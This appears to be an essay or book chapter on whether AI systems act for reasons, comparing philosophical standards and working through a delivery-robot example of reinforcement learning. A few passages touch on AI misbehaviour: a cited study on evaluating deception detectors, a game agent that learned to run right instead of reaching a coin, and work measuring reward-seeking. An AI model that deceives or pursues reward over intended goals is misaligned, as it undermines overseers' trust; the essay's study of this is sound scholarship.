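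To meet Davidson's standard, a machine would need one state that favours an outcome and another that represents which action leads to it. The two would have to combine, so that a change in either could change what the machine does. Some machines are designed to work this way. In classical planning, a programmer gives the system a goal and a model of its surroundings, and the system searches for steps that lead to the goal. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), which defends treating some AI systems as intentional agents, quotes a proposal to map the goal to a desire, the model to beliefs, and the intermediate states to intentions. A neural network may have no such states, because a policy can turn sensor readings into movements without representing any outcome. Theories also differ on what a desire is. On the reward theory, for example, a state is a desire because of its role in learning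 from reward.

Davidson's standard may still be too weak. His pro-attitudes include urges, so Quinn's man who turns on radios seems to have a reason. Davidson did say that a reasons explanation must indicate what appealed to the agent about the action, and nothing about a playing radio appeals to this man. But if a pro-attitude requires that something appeal to the agent, it is more than a disposition to act, and Davidson's definition doesn't explain what else it involves.

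### Looking good without being judged good

In his 2007 book *Appearances of the Good*, Sergio Tenenbaum argues that what a person desires appears good to them from some point of view, whether or not they judge it to be good. He thinks desire is like the optical illusion in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has them pointing outwards. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Under a standard based on this idea, a consideration is an agent's reason if it makes the action look good to the agent in some way and the agent acts because of that.

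This weaker standard fits Huck Finn's case, because protecting Jim can look right to him, and move him, while he sincerely judges that it is wrong. It also weakens Velleman's objection that people don't regulate their desires by evidence about what is worth wanting. Appearances needn't follow evidence either, since the lines still look unequal after someone measures them. The standard also explains what is missing in Quinn's case, where nothing about turning on the radio looks good to the man.

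Velleman's man in despair is a harder case, because smashing crockery doesn't look good to him, though it could still look like something he has reason to do. The main difficulty is saying what distinguishes an appearance of goodness from a mere pull towards something. When one line looks longer than another in an optical illusion, a ruler can show that the appearance is wrong. But a former smoker might feel pulled towards a cigarette while insisting that it doesn't look good at all. The word "appear" also suggests experience. If nothing can appear good to a system without experiences, nobody can apply the standard to a machine without first settling whether machines have experiences.

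A functional account would avoid that problem by describing what such an appearance does. Suppose that the robot has a fast network that scores routes and a slower planner that checks them. When workmen lock the courtyard gate, the planner detects this and chooses the service road, but the fast network still gives the courtyard a high score. That score would behave much like the look of the lines, because it would wrongly favour a route and persist after another part of the system had corrected for it. An engineer would also need evidence that the score tracks how well a route serves some goal, and not only how often the robot has taken it before, which would make the score a measure of habit.

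### Treating a consideration as a reason

Someone who believes that it rained in the night may infer that the streets are wet. If the first belief had produced the second through some freak event in the brain, this person would hold the same two beliefs but would not have inferred anything. Paul Boghossian argues that to infer something, a person must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. He calls this the taking condition. T. M. Scanlon similarly holds that people act for a reason when they take a consideration to count in favour of what they do.

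Whether this standard is weaker than judgement depends on what "taking" is. Scanlon explains it as a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason, which comes close to the favouring judgement. If a person had to use that attitude as a further premise, Lewis Carroll's regress would begin again. Boghossian tries to avoid the regress by treating inference as rule-following, although he suspects that rule-following can't be explained in simpler terms.

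A less demanding option is to read taking as a disposition. An agent treats a consideration as a reason if it is disposed to let that consideration bear on what it does in the way a reason should, whether or not it judges that the consideration is a reason. The definition has to cover mistakes. Koah lets the mountain lion's danger bear on his decision in entirely the wrong way, since he treats it as a reason to fight, but he meets the definition because he lets the danger bear on fighting as it should if it really were a reason to fight. Lilith meets it before she realises how much her friendship matters to her, and an ape could meet it too. The definition avoids a regress because having a disposition doesn't require another act of taking.

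An ordinary thermostat does not meet this standard, though it may seem to because it turns on the heating when the room falls below 18 degrees, as a person might for the reason that the room is cold. Like Quinn's man, it neither drops a consideration when new information undercuts it nor weighs one consideration against another. It would go on heating even if someone had put ice on the sensor, and however expensive the heating was.

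A more sophisticated thermostat could have a second sensor, discard readings when the two disagree, and delay heating when electricity is expensive. It would be weighing and discounting in a small way. A defender of the dispositional reading should probably accept this and say that treating something as a reason comes in degrees, with this thermostat near the bottom of the scale. Accepting this doesn't require saying that the thermostat has a view about the cost of heating. Anyone who still objects will have to add a further requirement, most likely flexibility. A person who is cold can shut a window, put on a jumper or go to a café, but this thermostat can only control the heating.

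Boghossian has a different objection to dispositional accounts of rule-following. People are disposed to make mistakes as well as to get things right, so their dispositions alone don't settle which responses are mistakes. Here the phrase "in the way a reason should" distinguishes mistakes from correct responses, and it presupposes some idea of how reasons ought to bear on actions. If a machine has a known purpose, that purpose can give us a rough idea of this. For example, crowds bear on a delivery robot's route because they slow the robot down or because it might hit someone.

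The relevant evidence is therefore a pattern of responses in varied situations. People can test whether the robot goes through the courtyard at noon if the crowd is behind a barrier, whether it pushes slowly through the crowd when the service road has flooded, and whether it responds in the same way to an obstacle it never encountered in training, such as a market stall. A robot that passes such tests has shown more than a fixed reaction to crowds. Running them doesn't require knowing how the network works, although examining the network might show whether the responses have a common source.

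### Weapons and the right reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that armies have a strong moral reason not to use autonomous weapons, which would choose whom to kill without a human decision. They allowed that such weapons might one day decide as well as human soldiers do, but objected that the weapons could not act for the right reasons on any plausible theory of acting for a reason. One theory requires a belief and a desire, and they thought a machine has neither. Another requires treating something as a reason, which takes either the belief-like attitude that Scanlon describes or the kind of salience that Mark Schroeder describes, which makes an agent find itself thinking about the consideration. They denied that AI can have either.

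They compared the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who can't feel the force of moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war even if he never shot the wrong person. But they accepted that weapons which made far fewer mistakes than soldiers might be worth using despite this objection.

Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects their argument as unsound. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues instead that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. That may be a good argument about war, but it does not refute the claim about machines.

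The best reply disputes that claim. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser were thinking of narrow systems that couldn't hold a conversation. For more ambitious machines, they cited thought experiments by Ned Block and John Searle, which many philosophers take to show that running the right program isn't enough to have a mind. Anyone who holds a functional account of beliefs and desires already rejects that conclusion. Someone who accepts it could still adopt the dispositional reading of treating something as a reason, which isn't one of the two versions they considered. Their sociopath example doesn't support the claim either, because a sociopath plainly acts for reasons, just not moral ones, so unease about him can't show that a machine has no reasons at all.

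### The best interpretation of what a system does

Davidson and Daniel Dennett both held a view called interpretationism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) states it as the claim that to have certain beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that are suitably interpretable as rational given those beliefs and desires. Dennett called predicting a system on the assumption that it is rational the intentional stance, and John Zerilli has since applied it to the explanation of machine decisions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that on this view a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever has to be true for those actions to promote those goals. By this standard, a consideration is a system's reason if it counts as one on the best interpretation of the system's behaviour.

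Interpretationism explains why people can confidently give each other's reasons while knowing nothing about neurons. On this view, one day's behaviour is also poor evidence of a system's reasons. When the robot takes the service road at noon, it may have the goal of saving time and register the courtyard as slow, or it may have the goal of keeping away from people and register the courtyard as full. An observer could tell which by watching whether the robot still takes the service road when people line it without getting in the way.

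The standard may assign reasons too freely. Dennett raised the case of a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which would explain why it never moves. He answered that attributing this belief and desire to the lectern doesn't help anyone predict what it does. Attributing such states is justified only when it predicts something that a simpler description would miss. Davidson was stricter and denied that creatures without language have beliefs.

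*AI Wellbeing* gives an example in which the attributions do seem to help explain behaviour. A language agent, a language model combined with a written memory and some means of acting, has many conversations in a day, and a party gradually takes shape. Without the goal of holding a party, little would connect the conversations. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses another example, in which a language model uses a new name for a new thing. This is hard to explain if models only pass on text whose meaning comes from human authors, as a library does, and easier to explain if they have beliefs, desires and intentions.

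Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how well beliefs predict what models do. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case they gave the model 16 separate requests, three about how likely something was and thirteen for a decision. They then inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the answers, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. They required that a higher number always make a positive decision more likely. Without restrictions of this sort, one number could encode any behaviour, and the test would be as easy to pass as the lectern's test.

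The most capable models passed. Predictions from the inferred number ranked their answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and weaker models did much worse. Some decisions were presented in three wordings with the same stakes. A model might read that it should act if the probability was above a third, that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. If the probability is p, the bet gains 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 1/3, so an agent that cares only about the average should start acting at the same probability in all three wordings. The strongest model came close to doing so, but weaker ones often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described a bet.

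This is good evidence for belief but not for the other half of Davidson's pair, because the prompts usually supplied the stakes. A model that follows stated payoffs has shown that it can use them, but it may have no preferences of its own about kidney disease. Each setting also included one decision with no stated threshold or payoffs. The probability at which a model switches its decision there would be a better clue to how it weighs a missed case against a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder also concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still refuse to call the number a belief.

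### Do language models act steadily enough?

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether the models also have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. One doubt is that a model can't do much if it can only produce text. They reply that a person who could act only through text would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. One version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as the proposer if it had previously played the responder.

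Coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running software, are stronger evidence. They break a task into parts, run tests and revise the plan when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set the agents' goals and that the agents they discuss start each session without memory of the last. They add that training may have produced a patchwork of shallow habits rather than a unified set of goals.

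The first two points matter less than they seem to. A courier whose employer tells her where to go still has reasons for choosing her route, and a person with severe amnesia still has reasons for what they do in the next few minutes. The patchwork is more troubling. It is close to instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein regard as potentially the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much that it is hard to see a single goal behind it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that context easily changes what a language model seems to believe, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

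Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to explain the variation. The first is that the model may have one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. But pleasing the user is vague enough to fit almost any output, so attributing that goal to the model risks being no more useful for prediction than attributing desires to the lectern. Their second suggestion is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry.

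Smolin and Wilder's results support the second suggestion. They had models reason about the same case several times, then sampled several answers after each piece of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them, so beliefs seem to belong partly to the individual conversation. Their other results are the best reply to the charge of instability, since wording had little effect on the strongest model they tested for this. But they tested single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, and it matters more for reasons explanations whether a model's goals stay fixed through a long task when nobody restates them.

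### Sharing a form of life

In his 2026 dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff argues that AI systems have no moral reasons, now or for the foreseeable future, because they don't share our form of life. The term is Ludwig Wittgenstein's and means, roughly, the shared practices and reactions that give a community's words and actions their sense. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* explains the idea in terms of a moral community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible, and to which AI systems do not fully belong. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) writes that a form of life is what allows humans to learn appropriately from moral examples. He accepts that artificial moral agents may still be feasible in restricted areas of public morality.

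Even if Graff is right, it doesn't follow that AI systems have no motivating reasons, because his conclusion is about normative reasons. An ape is hardly a member of the human moral community, but it may still go to the left-hand box for the reason that it heard food there. Graff argues separately that neither of the main accounts of motivating reasons allows people to attribute them to AI systems, but his appeal to a form of life doesn't establish this by itself.

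One could also resist the claim about moral reasons, because belonging to a community can be a matter of degree. Language models learn from what people have written, and people correct them. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a proposal by Mandelkern and Linzen that a model's words can have meaning if the model belongs to the human linguistic community, even if it has no psychology. If belonging is enough for meaning, it may also be enough for a model to take some part in moral practice.

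Holding a machine responsible is harder to make sense of. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would need to respond appropriately when humans blame it, and engineers could presumably try to build one that does. Graff could fairly answer that a robot that aims better after a reprimand has received feedback, and that blame between people involves more than feedback.

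### Which standard to adopt

Treating a consideration as a reason is the best default standard for judging explanations of AI systems. It excludes the scanning error that lowered April's rank, because the system isn't disposed to weigh a missing page as a reason. It also excludes Quinn's man, who would turn on the radio whatever else he learned. And people can test for it without deciding whether machines have experiences. The other standards are still useful. Davidson's climber shows that the disposition must produce the action, and in the right way. Interpretationism offers a method for finding out which considerations a system responds to across many cases.

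Singh leaves open whether a suitable pattern of responses is enough to represent a consideration as counting in favour of an action. If it is, the disposition is itself a modest evaluative state, and the third step of the four-step argument is true. If it isn't, this standard gives up on evaluative states altogether and makes the third step false. The evidence to collect is the same in both cases.

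| Standard | When a consideration is the agent's reason | Evidence needed from a machine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-attitude and belief | The agent favours actions of some kind, believes that this action is of that kind because of the consideration, and acts because of both | Separate states for the favoured outcome and for what leads to it, which jointly produce the action by a normal route | Deviant causal chains; mere urges seem to qualify |
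| Appearance of goodness | It makes the action look good to the agent, who acts because of this | A state that tracks how well an option serves a goal, moves the system towards it, and can be wrong or persist after correction | Telling an appearance of goodness from a mere pull; possible need for experience |
| Treating as a reason | The agent is disposed to let it bear on the action as a reason should, and this disposition produces the action | Responses that change when other considerations outweigh or undercut it, including in unfamiliar situations | Simple devices qualify to a small degree |
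| Best interpretation | The interpretation that best predicts and makes sense of the agent's behaviour cites it | Beliefs and goals that predict new behaviour better than a simpler description does, and stay steady when the wording changes | Attributing reasons too freely; rival interpretations that fit equally well |

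## Examining a system trained by reward

Whether the delivery robot treats a crowd as a reason depends on what training produced in it. Training by reward, which computer scientists call reinforcement learning, comes in several forms, and these produce different things in a system. A simple choice shows how they differ.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the robot leaves the depot by a gate from which it can't see the courtyard. If it turns left, it takes the service road and always earns a reward of 4. If it turns right, it crosses the courtyard. The courtyard is clear half the time, and then the robot arrives early and earns 10. Otherwise a crowd delays it and it earns 0. On average, turning right earns ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so it is the slightly better choice.

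### What training leaves behind

A policy-gradient learner adjusts its policy directly. In the simplest version, the policy keeps a number h for each turn, called a preference, and converts the preferences into probabilities, written π:

π(right) = exp(h(right)) / [exp(h(left)) + exp(h(right))]

Here exp(h) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power h, so equal preferences give each turn a probability of 0.5. After each trip, the training program changes the preference for the turn the robot took:

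h(taken) ← h(taken) + α × (R − b) × (1 − π(taken))

With only two turns, the other preference moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. R is the reward, α is a step size that limits how much a single trip can change the preferences, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward from this position. The turn becomes more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

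Suppose both preferences start at 0, the step size is 0.1 and the baseline is 4.5. The baseline is what the robot would earn on average if it turned each way equally often. The robot turns right, finds the courtyard clear and earns 10. The preference for right rises by 0.1 × 5.5 × 0.5 = 0.275, the preference for left falls to −0.275, and the probability of turning right goes from 0.50 to about 0.63. If the courtyard had been crowded, the probability would have dropped to about 0.39. Over many trips the rises outweigh the falls, and the probability approaches 1.

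It would also approach 1 if turning right were worth 50. The preferences therefore reflect which turn did better, but not how good either turn is. They also don't encode that the courtyard is quick when it is clear.

A learner of action values stores an estimate, Q, of how much reward will follow from each action, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Such a set of estimates is one kind of value function. After each trip, the program moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward:

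Q(taken) ← Q(taken) + α × (R − Q(taken))

If the estimate for right starts at 0, a reward of 10 raises it to 1, and a crowded trip then lowers it to 0.9. If the engineers gradually shrink the step size, the estimates settle near 4 and 5.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how this works when the reward comes several steps later. The program then corrects the estimate by a proportion of this error:

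R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The robot took action a in situation s and ended up in situation s′, where the best action is a′. The discount γ can make later rewards count for less. Suppose the courtyard gate opens only to a badge, and fetching the badge gives the robot a reward of −0.5. The robot's estimate for fetching the badge is still 0, but its estimate for turning right with the badge is already 5. If γ is 1, the error is −0.5 + 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for fetching the badge goes up even though the immediate reward was negative.

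A planner keeps apart two things that an action value runs together: where an action leads, and how good it is to end up there. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, describe a planner that picks the action whose outcome has the highest value on average. The score of an action is

score(a) = the sum, over all outcomes s′, of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

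where P is the probability that the action leads to the outcome and V is the outcome's value. Left scores 1 × 4 = 4, and right scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Butlin describes a planner called R-Max, which learns one table of where actions lead and another of the reward to expect in each state, and then works through every sequence of actions a fixed number of steps ahead. Researchers call planners model-based, because they use a model of their environment, and call the other two kinds of learner model-free.

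### Changing what an outcome is worth

After training, all three robots turn right, and an observer at the gate couldn't tell them apart. Now suppose the office building has less use for early deliveries, so an early arrival is worth 6 instead of 10. Turning right is now worth 3 and turning left is still worth 4.

An engineer types the new figure into the planner's table, and on its next trip the planner turns left. The other two robots have no entry for early arrivals, so the engineer can't enter the figure. The policy-gradient learner stores only its preferences, and the action-value learner stores a 5 for turning right, which would be the same if every trip had earned exactly 5. Both keep turning right until someone retrains them. With a step size of 0.1, the stored 5 would fall below 4 after about seven more trips through the courtyard. A policy that turns right 95 per cent of the time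 would change more slowly, because the last factor in its update multiplies the correction from each right turn by only 0.05.

Psychologists run a similar test on animals. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* cites outcome-devaluation experiments that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then give it the same food away from the lever and make it ill, so that it no longer wants the food. Finally, they return it to the lever but deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. If it still presses less than rats that never fell ill, it must be combining what it learned about the lever with its new dislike of the food. Rats often press less after moderate training, but after very long training they tend to keep pressing anyway, which psychologists call habit. So some of an animal's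 actions can be goal-directed while others are habits.

One complication with machines is that training may already have covered the change a tester makes. Suppose the robot's inputs had included the current reward for an early arrival, and the engineers had varied that reward during training. Turning right is the better choice whenever half of the reward is more than 4, so even a policy-gradient learner would learn to turn right when the reward is above 8 and left when it is below 8. It would then turn left at 6 without retraining or planning. A tester therefore has to change the outcome's value in a way that training didn't cover.

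The other complication is that "model-free" describes how engineers trained a network and may not describe everything in it. Byrnes notes in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that foresighted planning might or might not arise inside a model-free system, depending on the network's details. A large network trained by policy gradient could therefore pass the devaluation test. The example of the simple robots at the gate shows what each training method guarantees.

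### Does any of the robots want an early arrival?

The planner comes close to meeting Davidson's standard. V assigns higher value to early arrivals, P represents the right turn as a way of arriving early, and a change to either can change the turn. The action-value learner combines the evaluation and the representation in one number. The policy-gradient learner has little more than a tendency to turn right, like Quinn's man, who is disposed to turn on radios.

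Whether V is a desire depends on what desires are. Haas's *Reinforcement learning* discusses a theory that Timothy Schroeder proposed in 2004 and developed with Nomy Arpaly. The theory holds that states of the brain's reward system are the essence of desire, as H2O is the essence of water. On this theory, wanting your father to be happy, for his own sake, consists in being able to represent that he is happy and having a reward system that treats this as a reward. The theory also holds that strong desires move people strongly because they produce strong reward signals.

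By this theory, a robot would lose its desires when its engineers stopped training it, because early arrivals would no longer produce reward. Someone might accept this about a robot that runs on stored habits, but it is harder to accept about the planner, which still compares outcomes and changes course when their values change.

Haas points out that the reward theory covers only things people want for their own sake. Grinding coffee beans isn't rewarding, but someone who wants coffee will want to grind them. She proposes that to desire something is to unconsciously attribute either reward or expected value to it. Expected value is the reward a person can expect to follow from something, so it covers the grinding as well as the drinking. If her theory applies to machines, a deployed action-value learner wants to turn right and to fetch the badge, and a planner wants early arrivals too, but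 a policy-gradient learner wants nothing because it attributes no value to anything.

Haas's theory is more useful for explaining what a machine does, since most of the reasons people give are instrumental. But it also credits the action-value learner with wanting to turn right, even though nothing in the learner represents what the turn is for. An engineer asked about the turn's purpose could point to the planner's entry for early arrivals, whereas the action-value learner contains only the value 5 for turning right.

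### Facts that favour an action

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which use a model to search ahead can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. Butlin's argument, which Dung quotes, is that such systems represent and act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals".

Suppose the robot can now see from the gate that the courtyard is full of people. The planner's model assigns a probability near 0 to arriving early if the robot turns right, so the score for right drops to about 0 and the robot turns left. The bystander who says it turned left because of the crowd has identified a fact that counts against turning right, given the entry for early arrivals in the robot's table. The robot turned left because it represented that fact.

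Singh's version of the requirement is that a system must represent a fact as favouring an action, which may be more than representing a fact that favours it. The planner does much of this. Each possible outcome adds its own amount to the score of a particular turn, so the planner links the consideration to the action instead of just registering it. It weighs outcomes against each other by adding up these amounts. Like Koah with his mountain lion, it could also be right about the facts and wrong about what they support. This would happen if its model of the courtyard were accurate but somebody had entered the value of an early arrival with a minus sign. An action-value learner can't make that particular mistake, because if its 5 is wrong, nothing distinguishes an error about where the turn leads from an error about whether it is good to get there.

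If a suitable pattern of responses is enough for having the concept of support, a planner can meet even the version of the requirement that mentions favouring. Treating a consideration as a reason is an easier standard to meet and doesn't require a planner. An action-value learner that sees the crowd can store a low value for turning right when the courtyard is full. If it has trained in enough different conditions, it may also ignore people behind a barrier and push slowly through the crowd when the service road has flooded. It then treats the crowd as a reason to some degree. But it can't stop doing so when speed stops mattering, and in that respect its response is still a habit.

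Dung objects that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, meaning choice that combines separate representations of what actions lead to and how good the outcomes are, and thinks that acting for reasons takes more. When someone reaches for a cup, their motor system may calculate the results of different movements, but these calculations aren't among the person's reasons, because the person can neither reflect on them nor experience them. Dung therefore requires that the agent own its reasons, and suggests that this may take the ability to represent them as reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them. *Two kinds of purposive action* similarly distinguishes things done for reasons from unreflective actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable.

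If having a reason required reflection, the two-year-old who drags a chair to the counter would have no reason to do so, and neither would the ape that stops heading for the wrong box. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that animals without full conceptual abilities can have reasons of their own that apply only in particular contexts, as long as those reasons depend on each other and the animals can make mistakes. Dung's account is compatible with this, because it holds that beliefs together with reflection are enough for acting for reasons, and that there may be other ways for a system to own its reasons.

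The motor system example can also be explained differently. A person's motor calculations are largely cut off from the rest of what they care about. Someone may decide not to take the cup because it belongs to a colleague, but this thought plays no part in working out how far to bend the elbow. The planner's calculation isn't cut off, because it determines what the whole robot does, and any outcome in the table can outweigh any other. Dung could reply that the robot has no point of view for the calculation to belong to. That may be true, but Dung would need an account on which having a point of view isn't just being able to reflect.

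Reflection matters to whether an agent is answerable for its reasons. McAninch's Robert could disown his reason once he recognised it, but our planner can't examine its own table and decide that it has been overrating speed. Dung's condition therefore better explains when someone can hold an agent answerable for its reasons than when the agent has reasons at all.

Dung's conditions on belief are a more serious obstacle for the simplest planners. They require an agent's information to be separate from its motivation, to combine freely with other information, and to have parts that stand for things such as objects and properties. R-Max keeps its information and motivation in separate tables, but each row stands for a whole situation and has no part that means "crowd". If people gathered somewhere new, R-Max would have to learn about that situation from scratch. Planners that use neural networks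 as models may do better, and Dung thinks it conceivable that some current or near-future ones meet all the conditions.

### Whether the reason has to be learned

Fred Dretske wanted to explain how reasons can matter if neural causes already account for people's movements. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of someone who wants to write and raises an arm to switch on a computer. There is surely a neurophysiological explanation of why the arm moved, so the desire to write seems to add nothing to the explanation.

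Dretske answered that learning gives reasons their role in explaining behaviour. Butlin illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When red pellets are in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. Pecking in that state gets the bird something tasty, so the state comes to cause pecking, and it does so because it correlates with red pellets. Dretske concluded that the state now represents red pellets and that the pecking is an action controlled by thought. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because engineers built in the connection between cold and heating.

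Butlin replies that Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected this pattern to the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it pursues no goal. Training supplied the correct answer each time, and AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next. Butlin therefore also requires that learning be sensitive to instrumental value. The system must learn to do things partly because of what they make possible later, as the robot learns to fetch its badge.

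If Butlin is right, the software that ranked April probably isn't an agent, because companies usually train such programs, like the imaginary SmartCredit, to match past human decisions. If it isn't an agent, it performs no actions for reasons to explain. Even the robot at the gate isn't an agent if its only decision is whether to turn left or right. Computer scientists call that a bandit problem, and Butlin says systems that solve only bandit problems aren't generally agents, since nothing they do affects their next situation. With the badge, the robot is an agent, and it remains one after engineers freeze its policy, because its behavior still results from the right kind of learning.

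Butlin accepts the more surprising consequence that a second system could behave exactly like the robot without being an agent. Suppose engineers record the robot's choices and train another network to copy them, correcting it whenever its choice differs from the robot's. On Butlin's view, this network isn't an agent, because its learning took no account of what the choices led to.

Looking at a system's history has some merit, because we need to tell its mistakes from its correct responses when we ask whether it treats a consideration as a reason. Butlin argues that learning can supply a standard for this, much as natural selection gives hearts the function of pumping blood. But the copy's purpose could supply one too. If the copy responds to crowds, barriers and floods just as the original does, it would be strange to accept "because the courtyard was crowded" as the original's reason and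 reject it as the copy's. A history of learning is better used as evidence for such an explanation than as a requirement for it.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds instead that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in various ways. The planner fits this view best. Unlike Butlin's account, this view would exclude a simple action-value learner, and it would presumably include a planner that had learned nothing because programmers gave it its model.

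### When a state evaluates something

So far, the main reason to regard V and Q as evaluations has been that computer scientists call them values. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what a state would have to do to count as an evaluation. The talk is about experience that feels good or bad, but all of its conditions except consciousness are functional.

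Butlin proposes an input condition, that the state should track how good or bad something is, and an output condition, that it should motivate an action that amounts to taking a stand on that thing. People take such a stand when they stop touching a bruise, back away from a rearing cobra or try to see a beautiful view again. Butlin contrasts these actions with turning left at a junction because of past conditioning. Reaching the junction causes the turn, but turning left isn't a way of treating the junction as good or bad.

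The policy-gradient learner at its gate is much like this person. Its preferences also do badly on the input side, since they end up much the same whether the right turn is slightly better or far better. The planner's V does well on both counts, since it tracks how much reward an early arrival brought in training and leads the robot to act so that it arrives early.

Butlin assesses several real systems, including AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo had a value network that estimated how promising a board position was. It applied this network to positions it might reach several moves later, and the estimates affected which moves it was likely to make. Butlin considers these estimates good candidates for evaluative states, and notes that they have this effect during play, when no reward or learning is involved.

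Butlin compares the action values of DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, to feelings of motivation, because they are the end result of evaluating actions and don't feed into any further thinking. This may be a good reason to deny that they could be pleasant or unpleasant experiences, but not to deny that they evaluate in the sense that matters for reasons explanations. A motivation to act is the sort of thing Davidson called a pro-attitude.

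Many networks never receive the reward as an input. A separate program calculates it after the network has produced an output, so it can't affect how the network processed the input. Butlin concludes that being rewarded in this way doesn't involve evaluating the input. In algorithm distillation, however, a network's input includes its earlier observations, actions and rewards, and the network can connect a reward with what came before it. Butlin allows that reward might produce an evaluation in this case.

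### Language models trained by reward

Companies first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and then usually train it further by reward. Butlin (2022) argues that the first stage does not produce an agent. During this stage, the model's predictions don't affect what it reads next, so it can't learn to write one word for the sake of what it can write later.

Reward training changes this, though how much depends on what counts as an action. If a whole answer is one action, a model rewarded for each answer is solving a bandit problem. But each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next word, and a reward for a correct solution also strengthens the early steps that made the solution possible. Writing out a plan before solving a problem then resembles fetching the badge. The case is clearer for models trained to use tools over many steps,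 because running a test or opening a file changes the model's next input.

Reward training doesn't necessarily install anything like V. Proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI used in 2022 to train InstructGPT, trains a value estimator alongside the language model. The estimator predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, and this prediction serves as the baseline, like the 4.5 at the robot's gate. Engineers normally discard the estimator before they release the model. Another common method, group relative policy optimisation, has no estimator. The training program samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. If two of four answers to a maths problem are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, the baseline is 0.5. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

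A user therefore can't point to the value estimator as the state in which a released model evaluates its answers. This shows at most that engineers left no such component in place. If the estimator shared layers with the language model, training it may have left some information about value in those layers. A model could also have learned to evaluate in other ways. *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) reports evidence that reward training uses an evaluative representation that language models already have.

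A language model can still respond to something like reward. For example, a coding agent might read that its tests have failed, or a chatbot that the user is unhappy with an answer. This feedback is part of the model's input, like the earlier rewards in algorithm distillation, and the model can use it to decide what to do next.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against inferring a system's reasons from its reward. That engineers rewarded the robot for early deliveries does not show that it turns right in order to get reward. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever led to it. When someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the pleasure reinforces thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby", which are about pizza shops, not reward. Similarly, a robot that earns reward for putting away rubbish in a blue room learns to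 recognise rubbish and pick it up. Nobody expects it to start wanting blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to want reward.

Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that such systems need not care about reward. Evolution selected for creatures that spread their genes, yet people mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a game-playing system that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The system learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there.

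Turner's essay is about policy-gradient training, but Byrnes comes to a similar conclusion about planners. He compares a model-based learner to an agent with desires and a small demon that adjusts those desires to match when something turns out to be more or less rewarding than they implied. The agent plans to get what it desires, which is generally not a high reward signal. In the same way, our planner aims at early arrivals, and its plans don't include reward, even though reward put the 10 in its table.

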